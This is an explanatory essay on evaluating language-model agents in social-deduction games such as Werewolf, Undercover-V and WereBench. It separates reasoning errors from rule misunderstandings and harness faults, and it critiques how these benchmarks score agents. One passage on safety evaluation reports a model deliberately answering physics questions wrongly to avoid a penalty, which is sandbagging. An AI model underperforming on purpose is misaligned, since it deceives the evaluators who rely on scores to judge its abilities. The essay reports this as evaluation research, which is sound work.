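# Evaluating language-model agents in hidden-information games: telling inference failures from misunderstandings of the game

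## Hidden-information games and the ways an agent can fail in them

In a hidden-information game, each player sees only part of the state, such as its own cards or secret role. Poker and Hanabi are hidden-information games, but chess is not, because both players see the whole board. Social deduction games are also in this class. In these games, players try to work out each other's secret roles from talk and actions. The best known is Werewolf, which Dmitry Davidoff, a psychology student at Moscow State University, created in 1986 as Mafia. Andrew Plotkin replaced the gangsters with werewolves in 1997.

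Since at least 2023, researchers have had language models play hidden-information games to test whether they can reason about what others know, notice a lie, or tell one. When a model loses or says something false about another player, the cause is ambiguous. The model may have reasoned badly from good information, misread a rule, lost track of who was still alive, reached the right answer and then acted against it, or lied on purpose. The test software may also have garbled its reply. The final score does not show which of these happened, yet that determines what an evaluator can conclude about the model.

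### One round of Werewolf

The rules of Werewolf vary. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026), a study of how wording affects play among language-model agents, uses a seven-player version with two werewolves, a seer, a guard and three villagers. The werewolves know each other's roles, while everyone else knows only their own.

In an example game, Players 3 and 6 are the werewolves, Player 2 is the seer and Player 5 is the guard. On the first night, the werewolves attack Player 1. The seer can learn one player's camp each night, and Player 2 learns that Player 6 is a werewolf. The guard can shield one player but chooses someone other than Player 1, who dies and is revealed to have been a villager. Before the first debate, the players elect a sheriff from among volunteers. Player 6 wins, gaining the right to speak last and a vote worth 1.5.

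In the debate, Player 2 claims to be the seer and accuses Player 6. Player 6 calls Player 2 a werewolf and claims to be the real seer. Players 2, 5 and 7 vote against Player 6, while Players 3 and 6 vote against Player 2. Player 4, a villager, casts the deciding vote against Player 2, who is eliminated by 3.5 votes to 3. Two werewolves and three other players remain. The village wins by eliminating both werewolves, and the werewolves win once they equal the other players in number, so they need only one more successful night attack to win.

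### How a language model takes a seat

Suppose Player 4 is a language model. A program called the engine keeps the true state of the game, including all the secret roles. On Player 4's turn, the engine writes a prompt with the rules and the events that Player 4 is allowed to see. A parser turns the model's text reply into a move, and the engine updates the state and writes the next prompt. Google's *Rethinking how we measure AI intelligence* uses the word "harness" for the software that connects a model to a game and enforces the rules.

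*MINDGAMES* (Wang, Thöni and colleagues, 2026) describes a current arena of this kind. The arena hosted a competition at NeurIPS 2025, with 944 agents from 76 teams and 29,571 recorded games. One of its four games is Secret Mafia, a six-player version of Werewolf with two mafia members, a doctor, a detective and two villagers. A sample opening prompt gives a mafia player its role, its teammates and the valid targets for the night, and the model's whole reply is "[Player 0]". Even this short prompt has small flaws. It lists the player among its own teammates, and it asks for votes in the form "[Player X]" but writes the targets as bare numbers in brackets.

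Other designs add more processing steps between the model and the game. *AvalonBench* (Light, Cai and colleagues, 2023), an early test bed for the social deduction game Avalon, used a second language model for parsing, which reduced a chatty sentence about a proposed team to a set of player numbers. Models that year could not take in a whole game's discussion, so the playing model also had to keep a running summary, and any fact dropped from the summary was unavailable on later turns.

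### One wrong vote and its possible causes

Player 4 observes the events at the table, interprets the rules and the current state, forms beliefs about the hidden roles, and then decides what to do and say. An error at any of these steps could produce the vote against the seer, and the engine's record of the vote would look the same in each case.

Interface faults are errors that come from the prompt, the parser, the server or the game software rather than from the model. For example, a model might write that Player 2 is telling the truth and that it votes against Player 6. If the parser takes the first number it finds, the engine records a vote against Player 2 that the model never cast. The harness might also cut Player 2's speech from the prompt to save space.

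An environment misunderstanding is a mistake about the rules, the current state or the legal actions. For example, Player 4 might be unsure which claimant to believe and vote against Player 2 to force a tie, which under these rules brings another round of speeches and a second vote. If every vote counted equally, the result would be three against three and the plan would work. It fails because the agent forgot the sheriff's extra half vote. An agent can also fail by misreading the state, as when it swaps the two accusations in a long transcript and then reasons correctly from the swapped version.

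Now suppose Player 4 gets all of that right but still infers that Player 2 is the werewolf from the fact that Player 6 wears the badge. This is weak evidence, because any volunteer can win the badge, including a werewolf. Player 4 has made an inference failure, which is a wrong conclusion about hidden facts drawn from evidence and rules that the agent understood correctly. It is hard to establish that the agent did understand them correctly. *Beyond Sally-Anne* (2026) had models play a two-player coordination game and examined their reasoning traces using a similar distinction. When the two players knew different things, the most common error was losing track of what the other player knew. When they knew the same things, models made fewer errors, and the common ones included inventing goals and constraints that the game did not have. Of these errors, only losing track of the other player's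 knowledge is plausibly an inference failure.

The agent may also believe that Player 6 is the werewolf but vote with the sheriff anyway. This is an action failure, a move that does not fit the belief the agent holds or states. An observer who knew Player 4's belief but not its plan for a tie could easily mistake a vote based on that plan for an action failure.

An agent can also execute the wrong player without reasoning badly or misunderstanding the game. Suppose two players claim to be the seer, a role only one player can hold. If only a werewolf would lie about this, and nothing else separates the two claims, each claimant is the werewolf with probability one half. A perfect reasoner who has to execute one of them will execute the seer in half of such games.

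If the model had been Player 3, the same vote would have been good play, and a speech calling Player 2 a werewolf would have been a strategic lie. Undercover-V, a hidden-role game, forbids lies, which rules out that possibility, while work on Among Us tries to distinguish lies from mistakes.

### How much an accusation should count

A belief here is a probability distribution over the hidden facts. The usual standard for a belief is Bayes' rule, which gives the posterior, the belief a player should hold given the evidence it has seen. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) uses this standard for models' beliefs, partly because a model that departs from it is harder for its overseers to predict.

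Suppose that exactly one of six players is a spy, and a source outside the group accuses one of them. Write *p* for the probability that this player is the spy before the accusation, which is 1/6, or about 0.17. Write *r* for the source's reliability, and assume that the source is equally accurate about spies and non-spies: it accuses a spy with probability *r* and wrongly accuses a non-spy with probability 1 − *r*. Bayes' rule then gives

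$$P(\text{spy} \mid \text{accused}) = \frac{r\,p}{r\,p + (1-r)(1-p)}$$

Counting people gives the same numbers. Suppose the source judges every player in 100 such groups, which have 600 players and 100 spies in total.

| Source is right | Spies it accuses | Non-spies it accuses | Probability that an accused player is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 90 | 50 | 0.64 |
| 60% | 60 | 200 | 0.23 |
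| 50% | 50 | 250 | 0.17 |
| 30% | 30 | 350 | 0.08 |

The same accusation can nearly quadruple the probability that the accused player is guilty or leave it unchanged, depending on how reliable the accuser is. If the accuser is wrong more often than right, the accusation makes guilt less likely. A second, independent source with 60% reliability would raise the probability from 0.23 to 0.31, but a player who only repeats the first source adds no evidence.

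A misunderstanding of the game can also look like bad inference here. Suppose an agent reports 0.64 after an accusation from a source that is right 60% of the time. It may have updated incorrectly, or it may have updated correctly after misreading the rule that sets the source's accuracy and assuming 90%. In Werewolf, for example, the seer's checks are always correct in the version above, but in some variants the moderator gives the seer false results. Evaluators cannot tell the two explanations apart from the reported number alone, so they also need to find out what reliability the agent assumed.

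In Werewolf, information usually comes from another player with a hidden role, so an accusation is evidence about both the accuser and the accused. Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?*, measured how models handle this using 1,224 messages of suspicion or accusation from 200 seven-player games. Each tested model acted as a village-side observer. It rated the accuser and the accused from −3 (surely village) to +3 (surely wolf), read the message, and reported how far each rating moved.

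Across 40 open-weight configurations of up to 120 billion parameters, a direct accusation or softer suspicion from a trusted accuser moved the target's rating by an average of 0.94 when the accuser was a villager and 0.96 when the accuser was a wolf. The observer cannot see the accuser's card, so it should give equal weight to two accusers it has equal reason to trust. The similar effects are a failure only if the models missed clues against the wolves in the game history, so Yang and colleagues' interpretation of them as credulity seems premature.

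Messages from distrusted wolves are more informative. A werewolf knows who its teammate is and gains by accusing villagers, so its accusation should normally lower suspicion of the target. Such accusations raised suspicion by 0.30 in models of up to 4 billion parameters. They lowered it by 0.12 in models of 30 billion and above, and by 0.62 in a preliminary run with six frontier models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The larger models' ratings moved in the right direction, but the benchmark doesn't compute a posterior for comparison, so it can't show whether they moved far enough. The small models may have weighed the source badly, or they may not have understood what a werewolf knows.

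### Why a win rate cannot locate the failure

Most early work reported who won. In Avalon, the good players try to complete three of five missions, and a single saboteur on a team normally makes a mission fail. One good player, Merlin, knows who is evil. If the good side completes three missions, an evil player, the Assassin, can still win the game for the evil side by identifying Merlin. Light and colleagues put one language model in a five-player game with rule-based bots. ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) won 22.2% of its games in a good role, compared with 38.2% for a rule-based player in the same role.

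When the researchers had GPT-3.5 sort the other players into good and evil, it scored 76.0%, compared with the bot's 71.8%. They inferred that the model could deduce identities but not use them to make decisions, which would be an action failure. In games without discussion, GPT-3.5 won only 11.1%, and they suspected that it had trouble with the rules. Neither diagnosis is secure. The two deduction scores rest on different evidence, because the bot used only mission results while the model also had the players' discussion.

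In the evil role of Assassin, with discussion, GPT-3.5 won 66.7% of games, compared with 61.8% for the bot. It won all of those games by naming Merlin rather than by making missions fail. Another copy of the language model spoke for Merlin, and the researchers suspected that players revealed their identities during discussion. The win rate could therefore reflect either the Assassin's skill at identifying Merlin or Merlin's failure to stay hidden.

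Then there is luck. For a true win rate *p* and *n* independent games, the 95% margin of error is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At a 50% win rate, 30 games give a margin of about 18 percentage points either way, and reducing it to 5 points takes roughly 384 games. AvalonBench reports a 22.2% win rate for GPT-3.5 over a stated 30 games, which would put the true rate between about 7% and 37%. The actual number of games is uncertain, because six wins in 30 games make 20.0% and seven make 23.3%. Splitting results by role widens the margin. The arena's offline test for new agents schedules 96 games of Secret Mafia, which gives a margin of 10 points overall, but an agent will be the detective in only about 16 of them, so the margin for that role is about 25 points.

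Errors also make the Secret Mafia ranking in *MINDGAMES* hard to interpret, and playing more games would not fix this. In the final stage, played in October and November 2025, 444 of the 882 Secret Mafia games contained at least one error. The top-ranked agent in the division for small open-weight models made errors in 4 of its 130 games. Its opponents made errors in 129 of them, and 61 games ended in an opponent's forfeit. Games that ended early lasted fewer than three turns on average, compared with 8 to 12 for a full game. Wang and colleagues call this an "error-survival confound" and warn against reading the ranking as a measure of social deduction. The agent won 73.1% of its games, but much of that success may have come from staying in while others dropped out.

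The causes of those errors are hard to diagnose. The organisers attribute them to models working from outdated information about the game. That fits the 45 attempts to protect a player who was already dead, but it fits the rest less well, since in about 80% of the failures the engine could not parse the output at all. Unparseable output may come from a model that never understood which moves were legal, or from a prompt that shows two formats at once. Some errors also go uncounted. The Secret Mafia engine silently corrects invalid moves by the doctor and the detective, and the arena's Prisoner's Dilemma game, in which players choose to cooperate or defect, replaces any invalid decision with "cooperate" and so records no failures.

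The same model can win at very different rates depending on its prompts and how the work is divided. One team in the competition ran GPT-5-mini in Secret Mafia and won 15.0% of games with minimal prompts, 31.6% with strategic advice in the prompts, and 70.0% when one agent assessed the situation and another chose the action. Improvements can also differ by role. Another team's system, running on GPT-5-nano, raised its villager win rate from 16% to 60% over successive versions, while its mafia win rate stayed between 88% and 96%. Averaging the two roles would have understated the villager improvement.

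### A harmless model or a confused one

Safety evaluators use these games because they make deception easy to study. *Advancing AI benchmarking with Game Arena* (Kelly, 2026), which announced that Google DeepMind and Kaggle had added Werewolf to their public arena, presents the game as a way to test how well models deceive and whether they detect manipulation, without real-world stakes. A model that plays the werewolf badly may lack the skill to deceive, may be unwilling to deceive, or may have put its moves in the wrong brackets. Several teams in the NeurIPS competition found their models reluctant to lie outright as mafia. A failure caused by wrong brackets is no evidence that the model is safe, because a better prompt or parser can quickly fix it.

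The same doubt applies to agent tests generally. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists reasons a score can understate a model's ability, including missing tools, grading bugs, refusals and sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions wrongly to avoid a penalty for doing too well. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* covers 6,390 attempts at hacking tasks by agents built on nine models. A pass rate counts refusals and missed tool calls alike as failures to hack. One agent refused the task in 10% of its attempts, and two made a tool call on fewer than half of their turns, although their instructions required one every turn.

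Confusion can also make a model look worse than it is. A model playing a villager might say that Player 2 never claimed to be the seer when Player 2 did. The false statement helps the werewolves, and a reader of the transcript may well mark it as deception. But if the harness had left Player 2's speech out of the prompt, the model was accurately reporting what it had seen.

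## Undercover-V: a hidden-role game in which lying is forbidden

In a game where nobody may lie, a false statement must be a mistake or a breach of the rules. Quan, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Latent Intentions*, built such a game, Undercover-V, to measure how well language models infer other players' hidden roles from their statements. They tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-Medium and Mixtral-8x22B, all far behind the best models of December 2026.

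### The game and its prompts

Undercover-V is a version of Undercover, a party game that *Leveraging Word Guessing Games to Assess the Intelligence of Large Language Models* (2023) traces to the Chinese television show Happy Camp in 2012. Six players each receive a secret word. The five citizens get the same word, such as "banana", and the spy gets a similar one, such as "apple". Each player sees only their own word, and nobody, including the spy, is told who the spy is.

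In each round, the players take turns describing their word in one sentence. A description must not contradict the speaker's word or repeat an earlier clue. All players then vote at the same time, and the one with the most votes leaves the game. The citizens win once they vote out the spy. The spy wins if it survives until two players remain or if three votes in a row end in a tie.

A model therefore has to work out its own role as well as everyone else's. If it has "Ceylon tea" and three players describe a tea named after a British nobleman, it should suspect that the others have "Earl Grey" and that it is the spy.

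The ban on lying is a line in the prompt that all players share, and the paper mentions no referee who checks their descriptions. The same prompt allows the spy to be "vague or misleading", so the ban covers false statements but not all deception. Two of the three agent types also get a longer prompt, which instructs a suspected spy to blend in by describing the other players' word without lying about its own. A spy with Ceylon tea that mentions the nobleman follows the instruction to blend in but lies about its own word. The prompts give every player the objective of avoiding elimination but omit the rule that the spy wins by reaching the last two.

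### Abduction, deduction and explosion

Quan and colleagues divide the player's task into two stages. The first is abduction, choosing the hypothesis that best explains the evidence. Here the hypotheses are about players' roles, for example that Player 6 described a different tea because Player 6 is the spy. The second is deduction, drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. From the clues, the chosen hypothesis and the aim of removing the spy, a citizen can deduce that they should vote for Player 6.

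The formal definition is stricter than this description because it requires the clues to entail the chosen hypothesis, which they seldom do. If five players mention a nobleman and the sixth mentions an island, the sixth is probably the spy, but could also be a citizen who picked an odd clue.

The argument for banning lies relies on the principle of explosion, the rule in classical logic that a contradiction entails every statement. Suppose the record contains both "this tea is served cold" and "this tea is not served cold". The first statement entails "this tea is served cold or Player 2 is the spy", because an "or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. The second statement rules out the first half, which leaves "Player 2 is the spy". The same argument would also prove that Player 3 is the spy. Quan and colleagues conclude that games with lying are unsuitable for testing logical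 inference.

Explosion is easier to avoid than they suggest. Paraconsistent logics reject the principle altogether (*Paraconsistent Logic*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 1996). In one of the earliest, which Stanisław Jaśkowski published in 1948, each assertion counts as true according to the person who made it, so two speakers can disagree without every statement following. A program using classical logic can get a similar effect by recording "Player 2 said that the tea is served cold" rather than "the tea is served cold". Undercover-V needs some record of who said what even when everyone is honest, because true statements about Earl Grey and Ceylon tea would contradict each other if a program took them to describe the same tea.

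Lies cause a different problem. Suppose the spy holds Ceylon tea and falsely mentions the nobleman. A verifier who assumes honesty finds that this clue does not fit Ceylon tea, rules out that word, and wrongly concludes that the speaker is a citizen. The deduction is valid and produces no contradiction, but it starts from the false premise that the speaker is honest.

### The proof that the game is testable

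Quan and colleagues offer a proof that Undercover-V is "testable". For each word *s*, let φ(*s*) be a set of axioms that state its checkable features. The axioms for Earl Grey might include "it is a tea" and "it contains bergamot". A parser turns each description into a logical formula Δ, and the description passes the test *T* if

$$T(s,\Delta)=\text{True}\iff \varphi(s)\cup\{\Delta\}\not\models\bot$$

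The symbol ⊥ stands for a contradiction, so a description passes if adding it to the axioms for the speaker's word does not produce one. The rules require every description to pass. The result to prove is that all of player *i*'s descriptions, taken together, remain consistent with that player's word after any number of rounds *R*:

$$\varphi(s_i)\cup\{\Delta_i^1,\dots,\Delta_i^R\}\not\models\bot$$

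The proof is by induction. After one round, the result is the rule itself. Suppose it holds after *R* rounds. By the rule, the description in round *R* + 1 is also consistent with the axioms. Quan and colleagues infer that the enlarged set is still consistent, as long as the parser and the axioms introduce no "extraneous contradictions".

This last step doesn't follow. Suppose the axioms for Earl Grey do not mention temperature. A player can say "often served cold" in one round and "never served cold" in the next. Each description passes on its own, but the two contradict each other. Neither the parser nor the axioms is at fault, so the proviso does not help unless it assumes the result.

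The repair is to check each new description against everything the player has already said:

$$\varphi(s_i)\cup\{\Delta_i^1,\dots,\Delta_i^{r-1}\}\cup\{\Delta_i^r\}\not\models\bot$$

With this rule the induction works, because the rule now demands exactly what the step needs.

Medieval logicians argued over the same choice in a formal disputation game, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Medieval Theories of Obligationes*. One player accepts a false statement and must then grant or deny further ones. Suppose a player who is neither in Rome nor a bishop has accepted "You are in Rome". The player grants the next statement, "You are not in Rome or you are a bishop", because it is true and the accepted statement does not settle it. Under Walter Burley's rules of about 1302, the player must then grant "You are a bishop", because it follows from the two earlier answers. Roger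 Swyneshed, writing in the 1330s, had the player check each statement only against the one first accepted. His player denies being a bishop, and so grants an "or" statement while denying both halves.

The Undercover-V test resembles Swyneshed's rules, but the proof requires Burley's. Under Burley's rules, the order of statements matters, a drawback the repaired game would share. Once a player makes one of the claims about cold tea, they can't make the other. A referee would also be limited in practice, because the proof uses first-order logic, and no general algorithm can detect contradictions in it.

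Even a consistent record may not identify the spy. Quan and colleagues claim that a verifier can rule out wrong hypotheses until only the true roles remain. This requires some description to contradict the wrong word, which the rules don't ensure. For example, "a hot drink made from leaves" fits both Earl Grey and Ceylon tea. The proof explicitly permits vague descriptions, and a spy has good reason to give them. If everyone does, even a flawless reasoner who knows both words cannot tell the players apart, however long the game lasts.

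### Inference when speakers may lie

Quan and colleagues contrast their game with Werewolf, where they argue that lies prevent "reliable logical convergence" on the truth. This is correct for pure deduction with no limit on lying. Pelc (2002) likewise says in *Searching games with errors*, a survey of guessing games, that answers are useless if the person answering may lie at will.

Deduction works again if the number of lies has a known limit. In a puzzle by the mathematician Stanisław Ulam, one player picks a number between one and a million, and the other can find it with 20 yes-or-no questions if every answer is honest. If the first player may lie once, the questioner can ask each question three times and take the majority answer. This guarantees success within 60 questions, and better strategies need fewer.

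Probabilistic inference can work without a limit on lying if a player can estimate how reliable each speaker is. This is difficult in Werewolf because the werewolves choose their lies to distort those estimates. Some models still do well. In *SocialGym*, a collection of 22 social games (He, Zhou and Sap, 2026), GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o cast 77% and 76% of their daytime votes for a werewolf when they played villagers, compared with 43% under random voting. Their accuracy also rose from the first day to the second. The werewolves in these games included models as small as 1.7 billion parameters, which may have been easy to catch, and the four smallest models did not reliably beat chance as villagers. Still, the results suggest that a player can make progress even when others may lie.

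### Three kinds of agent

Quan and colleagues tested each model in three set-ups. They call the simplest the standard NLI agent, after natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. The agent receives its own word and all the descriptions so far, and must reply with only a description or a vote.

The attributional agent first writes out its reasoning about whether most of the other descriptions point to its own word. If they do, it concludes that it is a citizen. Otherwise, it concludes that it is probably the spy. It then describes its word or votes accordingly.

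The third agent adds Isabelle/HOL, a theorem prover, which is a program that searches for formal proofs and checks them. Before speaking or voting, the agent goes through these steps for the other players:

1. The language model treats a player's descriptions as facts and writes rules that connect them to the agent's own word. For example, if an animal eats nuts and lives in a tree, it might be a squirrel.
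2. The model translates the facts and rules into formal axioms, and its own word into a theorem to prove. It gets up to five attempts to fix errors in the code.
3. Isabelle looks for a proof. The description counts as valid if there is one and invalid if the search fails. Because results can vary between runs, the agent repeats the attempt until one outcome has come up twice.
4. The agent reads these verdicts along with the descriptions and decides what to do. It also keeps a guess at the other secret word, which it may revise if a player leaves and the game continues.

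The prover guarantees only that the conclusion follows from the axioms. The language model writes those axioms, and if it gets them wrong, a correct proof can support a wrong verdict. In one of the paper's examples, a rule states that a tea often infused with bergamot is "more likely" to be Earl Grey than Ceylon tea, but the formal version makes it certainly Earl Grey and certainly not Ceylon. In another, the statement that a wolf is an animal that does not live in trees becomes a formula that makes every animal not living in trees a wolf.

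The agent also checks whether a description proves the word, while the proof of testability requires only that the description be consistent with it. A fellow citizen's "a hot drink made from leaves" is consistent with the word but doesn't prove it, so it should fail the agent's test. An "invalid" label may therefore mean that a clue is vague rather than that it comes from the spy.

One sample game shows why little can be learned from the simplest agent's failures. Five attributional agents had the word "Earl Grey", and a standard agent with the word "Ceylon tea" spoke last. The first five clues all mentioned a British nobleman. The standard agent described a tea from the island "formerly known as Ceylon", and the other five voted it out. Quan and colleagues attribute the loss to the agent's failure to reason about the others' roles. But it may instead have realised that it was the spy and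 failed to act on that, or it may simply have obeyed the instruction to describe its word. The agent had no room to write down its reasoning, so the transcript does not show which explanation is right.

The same problem affects the comparison between agents. The attributional agent gets both space to think and an explicit reminder that it might be the spy. Either could explain its advantage, and the study has no control agent that reasons at the same length without being asked about roles.

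### What the win counts support

In the first experiment, GPT-4o-mini played the citizens and each model took a turn as the spy, with 30 games for each combination of model and agent type. The spies with the theorem prover did best:

| Model playing the spy, with theorem prover | Wins in 30 games | Win rate | Attributional Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 20% | 0.742 |
| Mistral-Medium | 4 | 13.33% | 0.664 |
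| Mixtral-8x22B | 6 | 20% | 0.779 |
| GPT-4o | 10 | 33.33% | 0.780 |

Even the gap between 10 wins and 4 could be due to chance, because a two-sided Fisher exact test gives a *p*-value of about 0.13. The games may also not be fully independent, since they used only ten word pairs and the models ran at temperature zero, which makes their replies nearly deterministic.

A spy win rate of one third sounds low, but it is about what a spy would achieve if the citizens had no idea who it was. To win without ties, the spy has to survive four votes, as the table shrinks from six players to two. If each vote removed a player at random, the probability of surviving all four would be

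$$\frac56\times\frac45\times\frac34\times\frac23=\frac13$$

The rule on ties would raise it slightly. GPT-4o's result could therefore mean that it blended in almost perfectly, or that the citizens could not tell the two words apart. He and colleagues run their games with random players to measure this kind of built-in advantage, and Undercover-V would benefit from the same baseline.

The second experiment set the agent types against one another. Spies with the prover won 17.08% of their games, attributional spies 13.75% and standard spies 9.58%. Each type played 240 games as the spy (30 games for each combination of four models and two opposing types), so these rates correspond to 41, 33 and 23 wins. Quan and colleagues describe the prover's lead over the standard agent as a 78.29% improvement, which is 18 extra wins. That lead is probably more than luck, but the prover's eight extra wins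 over the attributional agent could easily be luck.

The spies also faced different opponents, because no type played against itself. Standard spies always faced citizens with a more elaborate set-up, and spies with the prover always faced citizens with a simpler one. This difference may explain some of the 18 wins.

### How similar the words have to be

The choice of words can decide the game before anyone reasons about roles. Quan and colleagues tested seven word pairs and scored each pair's similarity with fastText, a model that represents words as vectors. The scores ranged from 0.2432 to 0.8384. For every pair that scored below 0.7931, such as "algorithm" and "mountain", the spy never won and the game ended in one round. Spies sometimes won with pairs that scored 0.7931 or higher.

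This is a useful control because it shows that we can learn almost nothing about a spy's reasoning from its defeat on an easy pair. But 0.7931 is not a general threshold. In a further test, the spy had no chance with "cow's milk" and "soy milk", which scored 0.8201, but the game was competitive with "Ceylon tea" and "Earl Grey tea", which scored exactly 0.7931. Words can appear in similar contexts and still have one obvious difference that gives the spy away.

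The number of rounds a spy lasted was a more sensitive measure than the win rate. On the milk pair, standard spies lasted one round on average and spies with the prover lasted 2.05, although neither won.

The main experiments use ten word pairs with an average similarity of 0.7981. Some are everyday words, such as "ethics" and "morality". Others are the scientific names of snakes, spiders and grasshoppers, so the model may also fail because it doesn't know what its word means.

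### What the Attributional Score measures

Win rates are coarse, so Quan and colleagues added their own measure, the Attributional Score, which multiplies two quantities and gives later rounds more weight. The first is the similarity of a player's description to a reference definition of the citizens' word, divided by its similarity to a definition of the spy's word. The second is the description's average similarity to the other surviving players' descriptions. They measure similarity with a model that turns sentences into vectors and compares them.

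In a made-up example, a spy's clue has a similarity of 0.60 to the definition of Earl Grey, 0.50 to that of Ceylon tea, and 0.65 on average to the other clues. Its score is (0.60 / 0.50) × 0.65 = 0.78.

The scoring formula contains no belief about anyone's role, although Quan and colleagues interpret a high score as good inference about hidden roles. A citizen who plainly describes its own word will tend to score well without inferring anything, and so will a player who copies the previous clue. A spy can raise its score by describing the citizens' word outright, which may mean lying, so the score can reward lying even though the game forbids it.

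They also point out that the highest-scoring models have the highest win rates. Some agreement is expected, because players vote against descriptions that stand out, and the score measures how little a description stands out. But the agreement is loose. Mixtral scored 0.779 and won 6 games, while GPT-4o scored 0.780 and won 10.

Asking players directly about their beliefs would be more informative. *MAgIC* (2023) asks each player whether it thinks it is the undercover player, and whom it thinks another player suspects. The attributional agents in Undercover-V already record a judgement of their own role before they speak. Comparing those judgements with the true roles would show how often losing spies failed to recognise their role, and how often they recognised it but played badly.

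### What the ban on lying leaves open

The ban does not even guarantee true statements, because a player can be wrong about its own word. In one example of the prover's input, a player describes an insect known for chirping, and the language model supplies the rule that *Saussurella* is a chirping cricket, when it is actually a genus of pygmy grasshoppers. If the player held that word, its clue was probably an honest mistake, but it would mislead a logical verifier as much as a lie would.

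An older example from *LLMArena* (2024) shows how such errors spread. One player has the word "sun" and the rest have "moon". Player 0, the spy, says "it's big and hot". Player 1, apparently a moon player, says "it's a source of energy", which is false of the moon. The model AgentLM-7B then suspects Player 1 or Player 4. *LLMArena* attributes this to matching clues with the wrong players, which would be a misreading of the state. That explains the suspicion of Player 4, who had correctly described a natural satellite, but suspecting Player 1 was a sensible inference from that player's false clue.

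Other researchers have interpreted results from the same game differently. *Is Your LLM Really Mastering the Concept?* (2025) uses Undercover to test whether models understand concepts, and *SOM* (2026) treats the undercover player's win rate as a measure of deception and survival. Quan and colleagues treat that win rate as a measure of inference about other players. The undercover player needs all of these abilities, so its win rate cannot isolate any one of them.

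Undercover-V doesn't test whether a model would lie to win or notice another player lying. It also has no discussion stage in which players explain their suspicions, so it misses the errors models make there. In Chameleon, a related word game in which one player does not know the secret word, He and colleagues found that GPT-4o never used the word as its clue but named it during the discussion in 96% of games.

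Researchers now use Undercover to train models as well as test them, which makes it more important whether the rules forbid false descriptions. The rules in *Exploring Multi-Player Social Games as Verifiable Training Grounds for Large Language Models* (2026) forbid players to name their word but do not require true descriptions. A model that learns from wins and losses under those rules could improve by reading the other players better or by describing a word it does not have.

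## WereBench: testing whether the rules or other players' persuasion caused the error

Players in Werewolf, unlike those in Undercover-V, debate before they vote, so persuasion is another possible cause of every error. *Beyond Survival* (Song, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from an earlier test of language-model agents. A model playing the witch, a village-side role that can rescue the werewolves' victim, rescued a villager during the night. The next day a werewolf falsely claimed to have been the victim, and the witch believed it. Song and colleagues present this as a failure to grasp the rules, but the model may have forgotten whom it rescued, or a confident speaker may have persuaded it.

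Earlier studies mostly had models play one another and judged them by coarse measures such as survival time. Song and colleagues wanted to compare models with skilled human play, so they collected human games in a dataset called WereBench and turned them into a test called WereAlign. In a further experiment on the same games, they tried to tell whether errors came from misreading the rules or from other players' persuasion by changing one part of the prompt at a time and checking whether the models' answers improved.

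### From television to multiple-choice questions

The games come from *Panda Kill*, a television programme in which people play Werewolf. WereBench covers more than 80 games and 100 hours of video, with 48 players, 30 roles and 15 variants of the rules. The variants matter because a model that learned the usual rules in training can make mistakes when a role works differently.

Human annotators matched each speech to its speaker and reconstructed the votes and night events. When two of them independently redid a tenth of the material, they agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.97 for speakers and 0.93 for game events (1 is complete agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The dataset's published total of 32.4 million tokens of speech looks wrong, because spread over 100 hours it comes to 90 tokens a second, far faster than anyone talks.

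Each question is set at a decisive moment in a game for the most valuable player on the winning side. The prompt contains the rules, the role claims, the public record of votes and deaths, and the speeches up to that point. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the questions from that player's viewpoint, following examples by human annotators. The correct option paraphrases what the player then said or did.

Gemini also wrote the eight wrong options. For some, it altered the situation, for instance by swapping two players' roles or hiding a clue, and worked out the best move in the altered version. For the others, it kept the real situation but reasoned with a bias, such as trusting a player for being friendly. People then checked the options.

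The speech questions cover five abilities: inferring roles, choosing a strategy, spotting deception, understanding persuasion, and weighing the consequences of an action. A model's speech score is its average accuracy across the five. In two further decision tasks, the model names the player it would vote out and lists the players it thinks are on the other side. The vote counts as correct if it matches the human's, and the evaluators compare the list with the true roles.

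The correct answer to one sample question depends on the rule for the Mechanical Wolf, a variant role that can kill twice a night once the other werewolves are gone. Player 7, who has this role, should hint that Player 4, a fellow werewolf, should "self-bomb" (reveal itself and end the day), and should point out two targets for the night kills. If a model doesn't account for the double kill, sacrificing a teammate makes little sense.

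### What counts as an error

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the best speech score, 0.720, followed by DeepSeek-R1 with 0.614 and GPT-5 with 0.603. GPT-5-nano came last of the 15 models with 0.317. That is nearly three times the 0.11 expected from random guessing among nine options, although Song and colleagues describe GPT-5-nano as close to random. Its score doesn't show how much of the game it understood, because a model might sometimes pick the right answer from its style. The correct option comes from a human's move, while a language model invented the wrong ones. Running the test without the transcripts would show how often this happens.

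Gemini's lead is also suspect, because Gemini wrote the questions and the wrong options. It did not lead on the decision tasks, where the answers are human votes and true roles. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp matched more votes (0.782 against Gemini's 0.733), and GPT-5 was better at identifying opponents (0.616 against Gemini's 0.561).

The larger problem is that the answer key is a human's move, so a model that finds a better move is marked wrong. In the Player 7 question, one of the wrong options also has Player 4 self-bomb but follows it with a different attack on Player 10. That plan may be worse, but nobody calculated the werewolves' chances under either one. Winning the game doesn't show that the human's move was better, since a player can make a poor move and still win because of strong teammates, as Song and colleagues themselves point out when they criticise win rates.

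The instructions to Gemini define the correct answer to a strategy question by what happened next in the game. The questions about consequences have the same flaw. Their category is called "counterfactual trade-off", but the correct answer must be something that actually followed from the action. A model that picks a likelier consequence gets no credit if the players happened to react in an unlikely way.

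A model's vote can also look wrong because the model lacks private information. A human seer votes knowing the result of last night's check. The models receive only public information, so a model in the seer's seat may have no way to reach the same vote. This would be an interface fault, because the prompt left out the result of the check.

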